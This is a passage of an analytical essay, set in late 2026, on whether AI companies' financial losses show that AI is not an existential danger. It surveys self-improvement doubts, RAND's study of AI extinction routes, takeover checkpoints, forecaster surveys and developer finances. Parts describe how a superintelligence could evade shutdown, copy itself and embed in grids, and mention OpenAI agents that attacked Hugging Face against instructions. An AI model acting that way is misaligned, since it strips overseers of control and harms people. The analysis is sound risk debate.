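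They prefer a policy of resilience, which means improving society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. This includes securing critical software, screening orders for dangerous biological material and building early warning systems. The main alternative is nonproliferation, which would limit powerful AI to a few developers whom governments could watch. They think nonproliferation would fail because the necessary knowledge is already widespread and training keeps getting cheaper. It would also leave everyone relying on the same few models, so a single flaw could do damage everywhere, much as computer worms exploited the dominance of Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

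They acknowledge that resilience has a drawback. Making powerful AI widely available helps people defend themselves against ordinary attackers, but it would make a real superintelligence harder to contain. Their recommendation is therefore partly a bet that no such superintelligence is coming, and they want policymakers to be ready to change course.

The journalist Derek Thompson discussed Kapoor and Narayanan's argument in May 2026, in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*. They replied the same month in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*. By their account, Thompson agrees that AI has so far affected jobs much as a normal technology would, but thinks it is abnormally dangerous because it develops abilities that even its developers don't foresee.

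Kapoor and Narayanan reply that slow adoption limits AI's effect on jobs, but that their case for safety doesn't rest on it, because an attacker doesn't have to reorganise a company before using AI to do harm. They argue that safety from misuse depends on whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, and on how well society prepares. They are fairly optimistic because of tools such as fuzzers, which find flaws in software by feeding it huge numbers of unusual inputs. Fuzzers have long been far better than people at finding these flaws and are free for anyone to use, yet they are now used mainly for defence. Kapoor and Narayanan don't expect the change to be painless, since schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended and freely downloadable models are only months behind the best.

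Even the leading sceptics don't infer safety from slow economic progress or disappointing products. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in September 2025, they found it strange that interest in their essay had surged after OpenAI released GPT-5 and disappointed many people. They suggested that anyone this had nudged towards their view might not have understood it. They had argued that the effects of AI would be gradual even if its methods improved arbitrarily fast, so a poor model was never evidence for their position.

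### Doubts about runaway self-improvement

Some people who argue that AI is dangerous predict that it will improve itself very quickly. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good proposed that a machine better than people at designing machines could design a better one, which could design a better one still, until the latest was far more intelligent than any human. The philosopher David Thorstad disputes this in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024).

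If AI helps to improve AI, whether its ability grows without limit depends on how much each round of improvement contributes to the next. Suppose the first round raises a system's ability by 10 points. If every later round gains half as much as the one before, the gains are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and their total never exceeds 20. If every round gains 10% more than the one before, the total grows without limit. AI helps to improve AI in both cases, so we can't tell from that fact alone which case we are in.

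Thorstad gives several reasons to expect shrinking gains. Good ideas tend to become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. He cites the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that keeping up the usual rate of progress in computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Research also has bottlenecks. If AI did 90% of a project instantly but people still had to do the other 10% at the old speed, the project would go only ten times faster. And large increases in computing power have often produced modest improvements. Chess programs, for example, have needed their computing power multiplied again and again to keep improving steadily.

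Narayanan and Kapoor add that AI researchers tend to work on the same popular ideas. The field sidelined neural networks for decades, and a single design, the transformer, has dominated it for most of the last ten years. If AI systems doing research did the same, they might produce many more papers without many more new ideas.

Evidence from 2026 partly supports the point about bottlenecks. Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), gave agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *At a glance*, a list of their essays, sum up the lesson as "AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research". Two cases aren't many, and engineering is a large part of AI research. If agents can do that part, the bottleneck is now judgement about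 what to investigate and which results to believe, and nobody knows how long it will remain one.

Thorstad's arguments make an intelligence explosion less likely, but they don't show that AI will stay near human level. Shrinking gains could still take a system well past that level before they ran out. In the example above, a system that needed 12 more points to overtake people would get there in two rounds, even though each gain was half the last. Carlsmith's argument also doesn't depend on an explosion.

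Thorstad's economic evidence is about the productivity of research, not the profits of AI companies. Profits would matter indirectly if the bottleneck turned out to be chips or electricity, which developers have to pay for.

### Are language models a dead end?

Another reason for doubt is that the current technology might not get much further. Large language models learn mainly by predicting the next word in a text, and McNamee suspects that they are a dead end. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio for work on neural networks, still thought in September 2026 that they were "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to the French magazine Alliancy. His main reason is that text contains only a small part of what people and animals learn by seeing the world and acting in it. A system that learns from text might therefore sound knowledgeable but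 plan badly in unfamiliar situations.

Many specialists held a similar view in 2025. In March, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a professional body, reported that about three-quarters of the researchers it surveyed thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce human-level general intelligence. Brookings cited this report and added that progress had slowed since 2023. Its evidence included OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which improved only modestly on earlier models and still made up answers about 37% of the time.

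If LeCun is right, language models should do badly when they can't rely on anything they have read. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit, tests something close to this with ARC-AGI-3, which puts an AI system in small game-like worlds without explaining the rules or the goal. The system has to work these out by acting. People can solve all of the worlds. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the test, reports that the best leading model scored 0.5% when the test was released in March. On 3 September the foundation reported, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, that the new model had scored 62.7% under the test's standard conditions. Astra also scored 99.9% with memory-management features that OpenAI had designed, but that score isn't comparable with the March one.

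Anyone who took the March score as proof that the technology had stopped improving was shown to be wrong within six months. Brookings's claims about slowing progress in 2025 also look weaker now. But the new score is much less informative about danger. Mistakes in these games are harmless and nobody is trying to stop the player, whereas an AI system that tried to seize power would have to plan for much longer against people who fought back. Narayanan and Kapoor had already warned against reading too much into tests. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but that was very little evidence of whether it could practise law.

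The score also does not settle the argument with LeCun. Developers now combine next-word prediction with other methods, including training by trial and error, so an improvement might come from those methods rather than the language model. The ARC Prize Foundation says it is not claiming that Astra has human-level general intelligence.

Even if language models are a dead end, other designs could still lead to human-level AI. LeCun doesn't think human-level AI is impossible, and he is working on designs that he hopes will achieve it. If he is right about language models, we should expect any danger to come later and from a different kind of system. McNamee connects the dead end with weak commercial results, but a model can sell well despite its technical limits or lose money while improving rapidly.

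### Could AI physically kill everyone?

Michael Vermeer led a RAND study of whether AI could kill everyone, setting aside whether it would try. He describes the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025). He and two colleagues started with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it.

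Vermeer and his colleagues did not find a way for AI to cause human extinction with nuclear weapons. Nine countries own a little over 12,000 warheads. The researchers concluded that even if AI launched all of them, the explosions could not reach a population as scattered as ours, and the fallout could not cover all the usable farmland. The fires would also produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs. The attack would be a cataclysm, but some people would probably survive and might rebuild.

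The researchers found engineered diseases harder to rule out. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave about 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. To leave only 4,000, a disease would have to kill all but one person in two million. They thought that a combination of pathogens could probably come close to killing everyone it reached, and that AI could spread them around the world quickly. But isolated communities would shut themselves off, and the AI would have to find another way to kill them.

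The third scenario was deliberate heating of the planet. Ordinary climate change would not cause extinction, because people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred megatons of them, less than the world's annual plastic production, could make the whole planet uninhabitable. The researchers, quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), admit that this "does present a true extinction threat" and could falsify their hypothesis, though they were unsure what AI would contribute. They also note that an attacker could combine methods, such as releasing a disease and then firing nuclear weapons at the survivors.

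To cause extinction, an AI system would have to make it a goal, control the relevant physical systems, get people to help it or hide its actions from them, and keep running after people were gone. Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly build such a system, perhaps without meaning to. He concludes that killing everyone would be immensely difficult but not impossible, which is less reassuring than the hypothesis he started with.

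The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that works to raise awareness of these dangers, objected in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025) that conquerors rarely need to kill everyone. The Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam. An AI system that gained control in this way could then do anything else, including causing extinction, with no time limit.

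The comparison has limits. A German army had already invaded, and the Dutch regained their freedom five years later because other countries defeated Germany. The AI case is worse in that respect, because nobody outside could rescue people if an AI system controlled the whole world.

RAND's work therefore addresses a narrower question than whether AI is an existential threat. It gives us reason to raise Q, the chance that humanity avoids every permanent outcome after a catastrophe, but only because it suggests extinction is less likely. We learn almost nothing from it about permanent disempowerment. It also barely depends on economic facts, except that an AI system could not outlast us without machines to run power stations and repair computers, and nobody has come close to automating the economy that far.

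### Human frailty and points of intervention

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct two further arguments from interviews, blogs and opinion pieces. (They also consider the complaint that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, which is about priorities more than probabilities.) The first of the two blames human frailty, meaning our ignorance, carelessness, selfishness and malice. In outline, it runs as follows:

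1. AI can pose an existential risk only in combination with human frailty.
2. We can therefore reduce the risk by guarding against the relevant frailties.
3. We have good reasons to guard against them anyway.
4. So there is little need to spend much on scenarios of superintelligence or AI takeover.

Swoboda and colleagues accept that many serious risks from AI depend on familiar human failings, but they find the conclusion unsupported. The first premise may not be true of every risk. Several research groups could each do sensible work that becomes dangerous only when someone combines it. A defender could call the careless combination another frailty, but by that standard every harm from any technology would be due to frailty, and the premise would be uninformative.

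They also argue that we might have to study takeover scenarios to find out which weaknesses matter. The OpenAI managers who missed an early warning before the Hugging Face break-in showed an ordinary human weakness, but they might have seen the danger if they had already thought about how AI systems could work together against their instructions.

The other argument is that disaster would take many steps, and humanity could stop at any of them. Steven Pinker's advice about an all-powerful doomsday computer is "don't build one." In 2023 Blake Richards and colleagues pointed out that a superintelligence would depend on people for electricity, chips and data centres, much as we depend on plants for oxygen. It could do without us only in a fully automated economy, which we could refuse to build. We could also refuse to let it control weapons. If all else failed, we could switch it off. Eric Schmidt,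 a former head of Google, asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice the danger and do that. By 2023, however, he was warning of existential risk himself, mainly from misuse.

Swoboda and colleagues think the checkpoints that come after a superintelligence is created are unconvincing. Such a system could hack into weapons, earn money on financial markets and store copies of itself in many places. It could also embed itself so deeply in power grids and banks that switching it off would cause chaos. They are more hopeful about the decision whether to build it, but doubt that developers would recognise a dangerous system in advance or agree to stop. No leading laboratory joined the pause that the Future of Life Institute proposed in 2023.

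The verdict on the later checkpoints follows partly from how they define superintelligence. A system that is far better than humans at almost everything will also be far better at evading them. The less capable systems that Carlsmith considers might well fail at one of these checkpoints. OpenAI did stop the agents that attacked Hugging Face, though late. Its subsequent delays to training went further than any leading laboratory's response to the pause proposed in 2023.

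Money matters more to the argument from checkpoints than to the other objections. Swoboda and colleagues worry that companies will play down dangers because they profit from more capable models. If those models sold badly, developers would lose less by stopping, so the checkpoint before building a dangerous system would be more likely to work. But a company close to bankruptcy might take risks that a financially secure one would not.

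### How far informed people disagree

People who have studied these arguments carefully still give very different estimates. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting shorter-term events, debated threats to humanity for months. The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, while the AI experts' median was 3%. The debate did little to bring the two groups' estimates closer.

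That tournament finished before the release of ChatGPT, and both groups underestimated how quickly AI would improve. The experts expected an AI system to reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the superforecasters in 2035. It happened in 2025. This is a reason to rely less on their forecasts about extinction, especially the superforecasters' lower one. We can't infer from it how much higher the figures should be, because a forecaster who misjudged AI's mathematical ability could still be right about humanity's ability to survive.

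The institute then asked 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics to work out why they disagreed. By the end, the worried group's median estimate for an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. But both groups thought that AI would probably surpass humans this century, and the sceptics gave a 30% chance of some extremely bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years, compared with the worried group's 40%. A large part of the disagreement was about how quickly the world changes. The groups also looked for near-term events that might change their minds. One of the best candidates was an independent evaluator such as METR finding that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown, but even that would probably narrow the gap between their estimates only slightly.

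AI Impacts, a research project, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. When it asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, the median answer was 5%. When it asked other respondents for the probability that this would happen because humans could not control AI, the median was 10%. An outcome can't be more likely to happen from one cause than from all causes combined, so the wording of the question influenced the answers.

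Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody should base policy on such numbers. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from millions of past accidents, but there are no past cases of AI destroying humanity and no precise model of how it would happen. This is a fair objection to putting any single figure into a cost-benefit calculation, and it applies equally to the sceptics' 0.12% and the worried group's 20%.

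## What "economic failure" means and what the record shows

AI can fail economically for its developers, its customers, the wider economy or shareholders in AI companies, and it can fail one without failing the others. A developer might lose money because its customers are getting a bargain, and shares in a very profitable company can still be overpriced. The evidence varies widely in quality, and some of the most quoted figures date from 2025 and describe models that developers have since replaced.

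### Developers lose money

Until October 2026, outsiders had to judge this mostly from leaks. Anthropic then published its prospectus, the document a company must issue before selling shares to the public, and added its third-quarter results in November.

A company's operating result is its revenue minus the costs of running the business, such as staff, computing and research. Its net result also counts financial items, including changes in the value of its debts. Anthropic's two results differ widely. In the second quarter of 2026, it made an operating profit of $974 million on revenue of $11.56 billion, according to The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO*. In the third quarter, its revenue rose to $16.96 billion, but it had an operating loss of $567 million. Its net losses for the same two quarters were $66.3 billion and $23.3 billion.

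Anthropic blamed the operating loss mainly on $5 billion of computing capacity rented on short contracts, which cost much more than long ones. The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* explains that the company also recorded a $2 billion non-cash charge for a programme that matches donations. Without that charge, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Anthropic says its customers wanted more computing than it could supply, which is better than losing customers. But short-term capacity is still expensive, and the company expects to rent more of it.

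The net loss for the first half of the year was $80.7 billion, and most of it came from convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. For example, an investor might lend a company $1 billion with the option to take repayment in shares that are worth $1 billion at the time. If the company's value triples, those shares are worth $3 billion. The company then owes $2 billion more and must record a $2 billion loss under accounting rules, even though it hasn't paid anything.

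Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* puts the charge for revaluing these notes and similar instruments at $72.4 billion for the half-year. The operating loss was only $693 million, and other non-operating items made up the rest of the net loss. As the company's valuation rose, the charge grew every year, from $1 billion in 2023 to $34.3 billion in 2025. Most of the net loss therefore comes from investors valuing the company more highly, which makes it poor evidence of failure. The charge is a real loss to the other shareholders, who end up with a smaller part of the company as the noteholders gain, but it is almost no help in judging whether Claude's revenue covers its costs.

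A more informative figure is the cost of serving customers, which was $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, against revenue of $16.3 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Anthropic therefore kept about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after serving costs, up from 12 cents a year earlier. After partner fees and marketing as well, it kept 66 cents. This is strong evidence against McNamee's view that there is no sign of business customers paying more than they cost to serve. Most of Anthropic's computing bill, at least $5.9 billion by the same estimate, went on training, research and its own use of Claude.

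A critic could reply that Anthropic can't stop doing the research, because its customers would soon leave for a rival's newer model. Research would then be part of the cost of keeping customers, and the operating result would be the fairer measure because it includes that cost. By that measure, Anthropic lost about four cents for every dollar of revenue over the first nine months of 2026, which is close to breaking even.

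The larger doubt is about how much Anthropic has promised to spend on computing. Reported totals differ by hundreds of billions of dollars, partly because Anthropic blacked out the figure in the first public version of its prospectus. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* gives a total of at least $518 billion over a decade, from a confidential draft that Reuters saw in September. Fortune later counted between $542 billion and $567 billion, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*. MarketWatch estimated up to $807 billion, but IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* warns that this sum mixed firm commitments with possible spending.

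In its amendments, Anthropic gave the total as $895.4 billion on 2 November and $900.9 billion on 10 November, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion of this falls due in the year to September 2027. Anthropic expects to incur about half the total by the end of 2030, and much of the rest extends to 2045.

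At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic would take in about $68 billion a year, and the coming year's commitments alone would use up all of it. It can afford this for a while because its revenue is still growing and, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*, it held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. After that it will need far more revenue than it has now, or more money from investors. Lenders seem to be aware of this risk. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* describes how Broadcom and Google, which profit when Anthropic uses more of their chips, have made loans for its computing more attractive by agreeing to absorb part of the losses if Anthropic stops paying.

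OpenAI has published no prospectus. Its recent figures come from documents it gave to investors, which the Wall Street Journal saw, so we should treat them as unaudited. Jin's *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion* reports "adjusted" operating results, which leave out some expenses. Anthropic also publishes adjusted results, but the two companies may leave out different expenses.

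| 2026 | Anthropic, Q2 | Anthropic, Q3 | OpenAI, Q2 | OpenAI, Q3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6bn | $17.0bn | about $6.7bn | about $10bn |
| Adjusted operating result | +$2.2bn | +$2.5bn | −$10.1bn | −$10.9bn |
| Adjusted result per dollar of revenue | +$0.19 | +$0.15 | −$1.50 | −$1.09 |

The adjustment makes OpenAI's loss look considerably smaller by leaving out staff pay in shares. That pay came to $2.6 billion in the third quarter, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a Chinese report based on the Journal's. Including it brings the loss to about $13.5 billion.

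Even OpenAI's revenue has been hard to establish. In September, reports put its annualised revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, at nearly $70 billion. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) corrected this to $50 billion. The higher figure came from investors who had applied a 70% growth rate to their own August estimate of $40 billion and overlooked a difference in how OpenAI and Anthropic calculate annualised revenue (Hindustan Times, *Why is OpenAI's annualized revenue $20 billion below earlier estimates?*). At the end of November the figure was still $50 billion, about 20% below OpenAI's internal target.

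In late 2026, OpenAI is losing a great deal of money. Anthropic's business currently roughly breaks even, but it has made commitments that depend on enormous growth. Despite its losses, Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in November in the largest public share sale on record, and another $26 billion in a private sale to business partners, according to *Anthropic clinches biggest IPO ever with $81 billion offering* (2026).

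### Customers see no return

The best-known evidence for this claim is that 95% of organisations get no return from generative AI. The figure comes from *The GenAI Divide* (2025), by Aditya Challapally and colleagues at NANDA, an MIT project that develops infrastructure for AI agents. In the first half of 2025 they reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects, interviewed people from 52 organisations and surveyed 153 senior leaders at industry conferences.

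The 95% figure counts every organisation that had not succeeded with an AI tool built for a particular business task. About 60% of organisations had evaluated such tools, 20% had run a pilot, and 5% had put one into use and seen a marked, lasting effect on productivity or profit. Most of the 95% had therefore never run a pilot. About one in four of the organisations that ran one succeeded, which is a much less startling result for new business software. More organisations, about 40%, had deployed general chatbots such as ChatGPT, though Challapally and colleagues thought these mostly helped individual workers without affecting profits.

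The study has other weaknesses. The sample was small and not random, and "success" was based on interviews with users and executives, without a check against company accounts. NANDA also stood to benefit from the diagnosis, since the report recommends the kind of adaptable agents that the project supports. The study is reasonable evidence that many companies struggled to build useful AI tools in early 2025, but it can't support a precise failure rate and is too old to describe late 2026.

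The consultancy McKinsey found in *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) that 40% of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect on their earnings before interest and tax stayed at 37%.

These results are a problem for both sides. If 37% of companies see some effect on earnings, 95% can't be getting nothing. But the use of agents grew by about half in a year while the share of companies reporting a financial benefit stayed the same. McKinsey relied on companies' own reports, and "any effect" could be very small. Earnings are also an imperfect measure of whether AI works. If every law firm in a city uses AI to draft contracts more cheaply and they compete by lowering their fees, clients benefit but the firms' profits may not change.

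Customers' spending is another kind of evidence. Observer reports that about 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who pay by usage. Its existing business customers as a group spent about nine times as much in the third quarter as they had a year earlier, and more than 11,900 customers now bring in at least $100,000 a year each. Companies that pay by usage can cut back when they like, so most of these customers probably don't find the product worthless. Some may still be experimenting or copying their competitors, and heavy users of Claude are not typical companies. The claim that customers in general see no return is now hard to defend, but McKinsey's survey fits the weaker claim that most companies can't yet find the return in their earnings.

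### Productivity does not rise

Sceptics who doubt that AI makes workers more productive often cite a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025 with 16 experienced programmers, who worked on large open-source projects they knew well. The programmers supplied 246 real tasks, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. They took 19% longer on the tasks where AI was allowed. Before starting, they had expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had reduced it by 20%.

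The slowdown is now mainly of historical interest, because it involved models that are well over a year old and people who knew their projects so thoroughly that AI was unlikely to help them much. The gap between what they believed and what happened will stay relevant for longer, because it gives us a reason to distrust anyone's impression of how much time AI saves them, including the impressions that executives report in surveys.

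METR began a larger trial later in 2025 and described the results in *We are changing our developer productivity experiment design* (February 2026). Programmers from the original trial now took about 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited programmers about 4% less, but both margins of error included no effect. Some programmers refused to take part, or held back certain tasks, because they didn't want to work without AI. AI probably helped these people and tasks most, so METR thinks the real saving was larger than it measured, though it describes its data as weak evidence of how large.

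Faster programming does not automatically produce more software that people want. *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (MIT Sloan, September 2026) describes research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI increased coding activity by up to 180%. Software releases rose by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match.

Bottlenecks can explain most of a gap like this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a release takes 100 hours, with 30 spent writing code and 70 spent deciding what to build, testing it and getting approval. If AI makes writing code 2.8 times as fast, those 30 hours shrink to about 11 and the release takes 81 hours, so the team can put out only about 24% more releases. The lack of extra downloads needs a different explanation. Perhaps the additional software was less useful, or people have no time to try more of it.

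The claim that AI does not make programmers more productive is much weaker than it was in mid-2025, but whether AI has made the whole economy much more productive is still unsettled. Programming suits AI unusually well because a computer can check much of the work. And if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that adoption is slow, national productivity figures would take a long time to improve even if the tools were excellent.

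### AI shares are overpriced

Many investors came to suspect this in the autumn of 2026. The Nasdaq, an American stock index dominated by technology companies, fell more than 11% between early October and 19 November, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). The shares and bonds of companies such as CoreWeave, which rents out computing capacity, fell sharply, partly because of rising interest rates. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic IPO stands alone as AI market jitters sideline others* (2026) reports that several data-centre companies postponed or withdrew their share sales.

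Bad news about OpenAI's revenue also pushed AI shares down, first when the $70 billion estimate turned out to be wrong and again on 4 December, when the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's growth had stalled. Business Standard's *OpenAI misses revenue target, triggering global AI stock selloff* quotes Kyle Rodda, an analyst at Capital.com, who attributed the whole autumn decline to fears that AI was earning less than hoped and that investment would shrink as a result.

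The case that the shares are overpriced starts from the size of the profits needed to justify their price. New Constructs, a research firm, valued Anthropic at $150 billion in October, according to Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap*. The company went public the following month at about ten times that valuation. In June, PitchBook (2026), which supplies data on private companies, had calculated that justifying Anthropic's earlier valuation of $965 billion would require revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030, with 40% to 50% of it left after the direct costs of providing the service. If that margin fell below 35%, the company would be worth 70% to 81% less.

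Anthropic's annualised revenue was $81 billion at the end of October. It would have to grow by roughly 45% to 60% a year until 2030 to reach PitchBook's range. Few companies of that size have grown that fast for that long. The price has risen since June, so buyers are now counting on even more growth.

Optimists can answer that Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew about twelvefold in a year, so growth of 60% would be a sharp slowdown. The prospectus also showed a better margin than PitchBook had assumed, with about 85% of revenue left after serving costs, though PitchBook may have counted more costs. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026), a writer who follows the industry closely, calls the company profitable because more cash came in than went out in the first half of the year. That is generous, since the company had an operating loss over the same period, but the positive cash flow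 does make a sudden collapse less likely.

We can't settle the disagreement by watching the share price. Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each. CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades* reports that they opened at $111.50 on 19 November, fell as low as $73.85 six days later, and reached a record $122.18 on 3 December. The price moved because investors were changing their minds about profits many years away, not because Claude's usefulness had changed as much. Small changes in assumptions greatly change estimates of those profits. The shares may well be overpriced, but nobody will know until we see whether the profits arrive.

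Even if the shares are overpriced, the technology could still succeed, as the internet did after the dot-com crash.

### Losing money and lacking ability

A company's profit depends on the price it can charge as well as on what its product can do, and competition can lower the price while the product improves. Suppose a developer's model completes a million tasks a year. The developer charges $10 a task, and each task is worth $15 to the user. Serving the tasks costs $4 million, and research costs $5 million. Then a rival releases a comparable model, and the developer has to halve its price. In the same year, its own model improves, so each task is now worth $18 to the user.

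| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Price per task | $10 | $5 |
| Value of a task to the user | $15 | $18 |
| Developer's revenue | $10m | $5m |
| Serving costs and research | $9m | $9m |
| Developer's operating result | +$1m | −$4m |
| Users' gain (value minus price) | $5m | $13m |

The developer is $5 million worse off and its users are $8 million better off. Of that $8 million, $5 million is money the developer used to collect and $3 million comes from the improvement in the model. Someone who saw only the developer's accounts would conclude that AI was failing, even though it became more capable and more valuable to its users that year. Lower prices would probably attract more work, but even if users bought twice as many tasks and serving costs doubled, the developer would still lose $3 million.

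The developer could immediately return to a profit of $1 million a year by ending its research, but its model would stop improving. So a loss can partly reflect how much a company is spending to make its next model more capable. Anthropic's figures for the first half of 2026 fit this pattern, since its operating loss was far smaller than its spending on training and research.

Actual prices are falling, as in the example. Jin reports that OpenAI has cut the prices of its latest models to win customers from Anthropic. Anthropic says that Opus 5.5 costs users about 40% less per task than Opus 5 did, and that Fable 5.1 costs about 25% less than Fable 5 for typical work. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic attributes these savings partly to greater efficiency and claims to have protected its margins. A seller whose model becomes cheaper to run can lower its prices without reducing its profits.

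An AI company can lose a lot of money while its models become more capable. OpenAI lost more than a dollar for every dollar of revenue in the quarter it released GPT-6 Astra, which did much better than earlier models on ARC-AGI-3.

Some losses do reflect a model's lack of ability. If customers try a model, find that it can't do the work and stop paying, the seller's accounts will look much like those of a seller in a price war. To tell the two apart, we need to know what happened to prices, how much customers used the model and how well it performed. The Journal attributed much of OpenAI's stalled growth in the autumn to a slow start for its GPT-6.2 model. The model may have disappointed people, or they may have preferred a rival's.

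## How much economic failure says about danger

A developer can lose money because of a price war or because its model is bad, so its losses are an unreliable guide to what AI can do and an even less reliable guide to whether AI is dangerous. Several writers have nonetheless inferred from commercial failure that AI is safe, usually in a sentence or two and without explaining the steps.

### The argument as its supporters put it

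Brian Merchant made an early version of the argument in 2024, just after technology shares fell sharply. In his newsletter, Blood in the Machine, he wrote that a technology people had called an existential threat a year earlier was now worrying investors because it was "apparently incapable of generating passable marketing emails reliably enough". He predicted that generative AI had peaked as a business, unless a vastly improved model or a breakthrough product came along.

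A year later, the Los Angeles Times columnist Michael Hiltzik (2025) wrote in *Say farewell to AI bubble, prepare for the crash* that the perception of AI as a growing threat to humanity "came to a screeching halt" on 7 August 2025, the day OpenAI released GPT-5. He called the model a bust and added that none of the AI laboratories had turned a profit.

In *The Real AI Threat is the Bubble, not the Apocalypse* (2026), Matthew Scherer argues that language models will always make errors because they produce plausible text regardless of whether it is true. He adds that AI has produced no measurable rise in national productivity and that most companies see no return on it. He concludes that fears of mass job losses are as speculative as fears of extinction, and that the real danger is a financial crash. An October 2026 article by McNamee, introduced with the words "Rogue technology is not going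 to kill us", reached much the same conclusion.

David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, is often grouped with these writers because he declared in August 2025 that the "Doomer narratives were wrong". He was disputing the prediction that one model would improve itself and leave the others far behind, when in fact the leading models had similar scores and kept overtaking each other. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) took his main point to be that several strong models were competing and no single one was likely to dominate. His argument doesn't rest on economic failure, and his full post, which Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reproduces, praises the industry's progress.

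Marginal Revolution agreed with Sacks and was also "quite pleased" with GPT-5. Hiltzik thought it was a bad model, but both observed that it was not a sudden leap and counted its release against the more extreme predictions. The lack of a sudden leap is a reasonable point against runaway self-improvement, but it has nothing to do with profits, and Carlsmith's argument doesn't depend on one system getting ahead of the rest.

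### The steps in between

The argument from economic failure seems to need something like the following premises:

1. An AI system would have to be very able to cause an existential catastrophe.
2. A very able system would be worth a lot to customers.
3. Its developer would turn that value into profit before the system became dangerous.
4. AI developers are not making a profit.
5. So dangerous AI is not near.

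Premise 2 is weaker than it seems because a business needs reliability more than an attacker does. Merchant's line about marketing emails is persuasive because we expect a machine that could outwit governments to be able to write to a company's customers. But if an agent succeeds at one attempt in ten, no company would let it run the payroll, while a criminal who set it on a thousand targets would get into about a hundred of them. The agents that broke into Hugging Face worked together so badly that they would have done a company's work poorly.

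This reply is more convincing about misuse than about loss of control. To seize and keep power, a system would have to escape notice, or resist the people who noticed, for a long time, and that would require much of the reliability that customers want to pay for. So premise 2 is probably right about the systems that worry Carlsmith, even if it is wrong about some other systems that could do serious harm.

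Premise 3 is more doubtful. Competition can leave users with most of a model's value. The profit would also have to come before the danger, which depends on whether AI changes the economy first. Premise 4 was a fair description of the leading start-ups in August 2025, but Anthropic has since come close to breaking even.

Even if all four premises were true, they would show only that the danger is not near, which is much weaker than the claim in McNamee's headline.

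McNamee also undermines the inference by conceding that, in his view, the industry has spent so much that financial success is now nearly impossible "irrespective of the quality of any company's products". If he is right, even a developer with an extremely able model would lose money, so its losses would not be evidence of how able the model was. His claim that language models make errors nobody can fix might still be a reason to think they are not dangerous, but the losses would not strengthen it.

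Scherer thinks a crash is likely even if AI eventually transforms the economy, because many data centres depend on loans that fall due within the next few years. AI could earn too little to repay those loans on time and still change the world later, in which case a crash would mainly show that lenders had expected the money too soon.

### What people who fear AI said in reply

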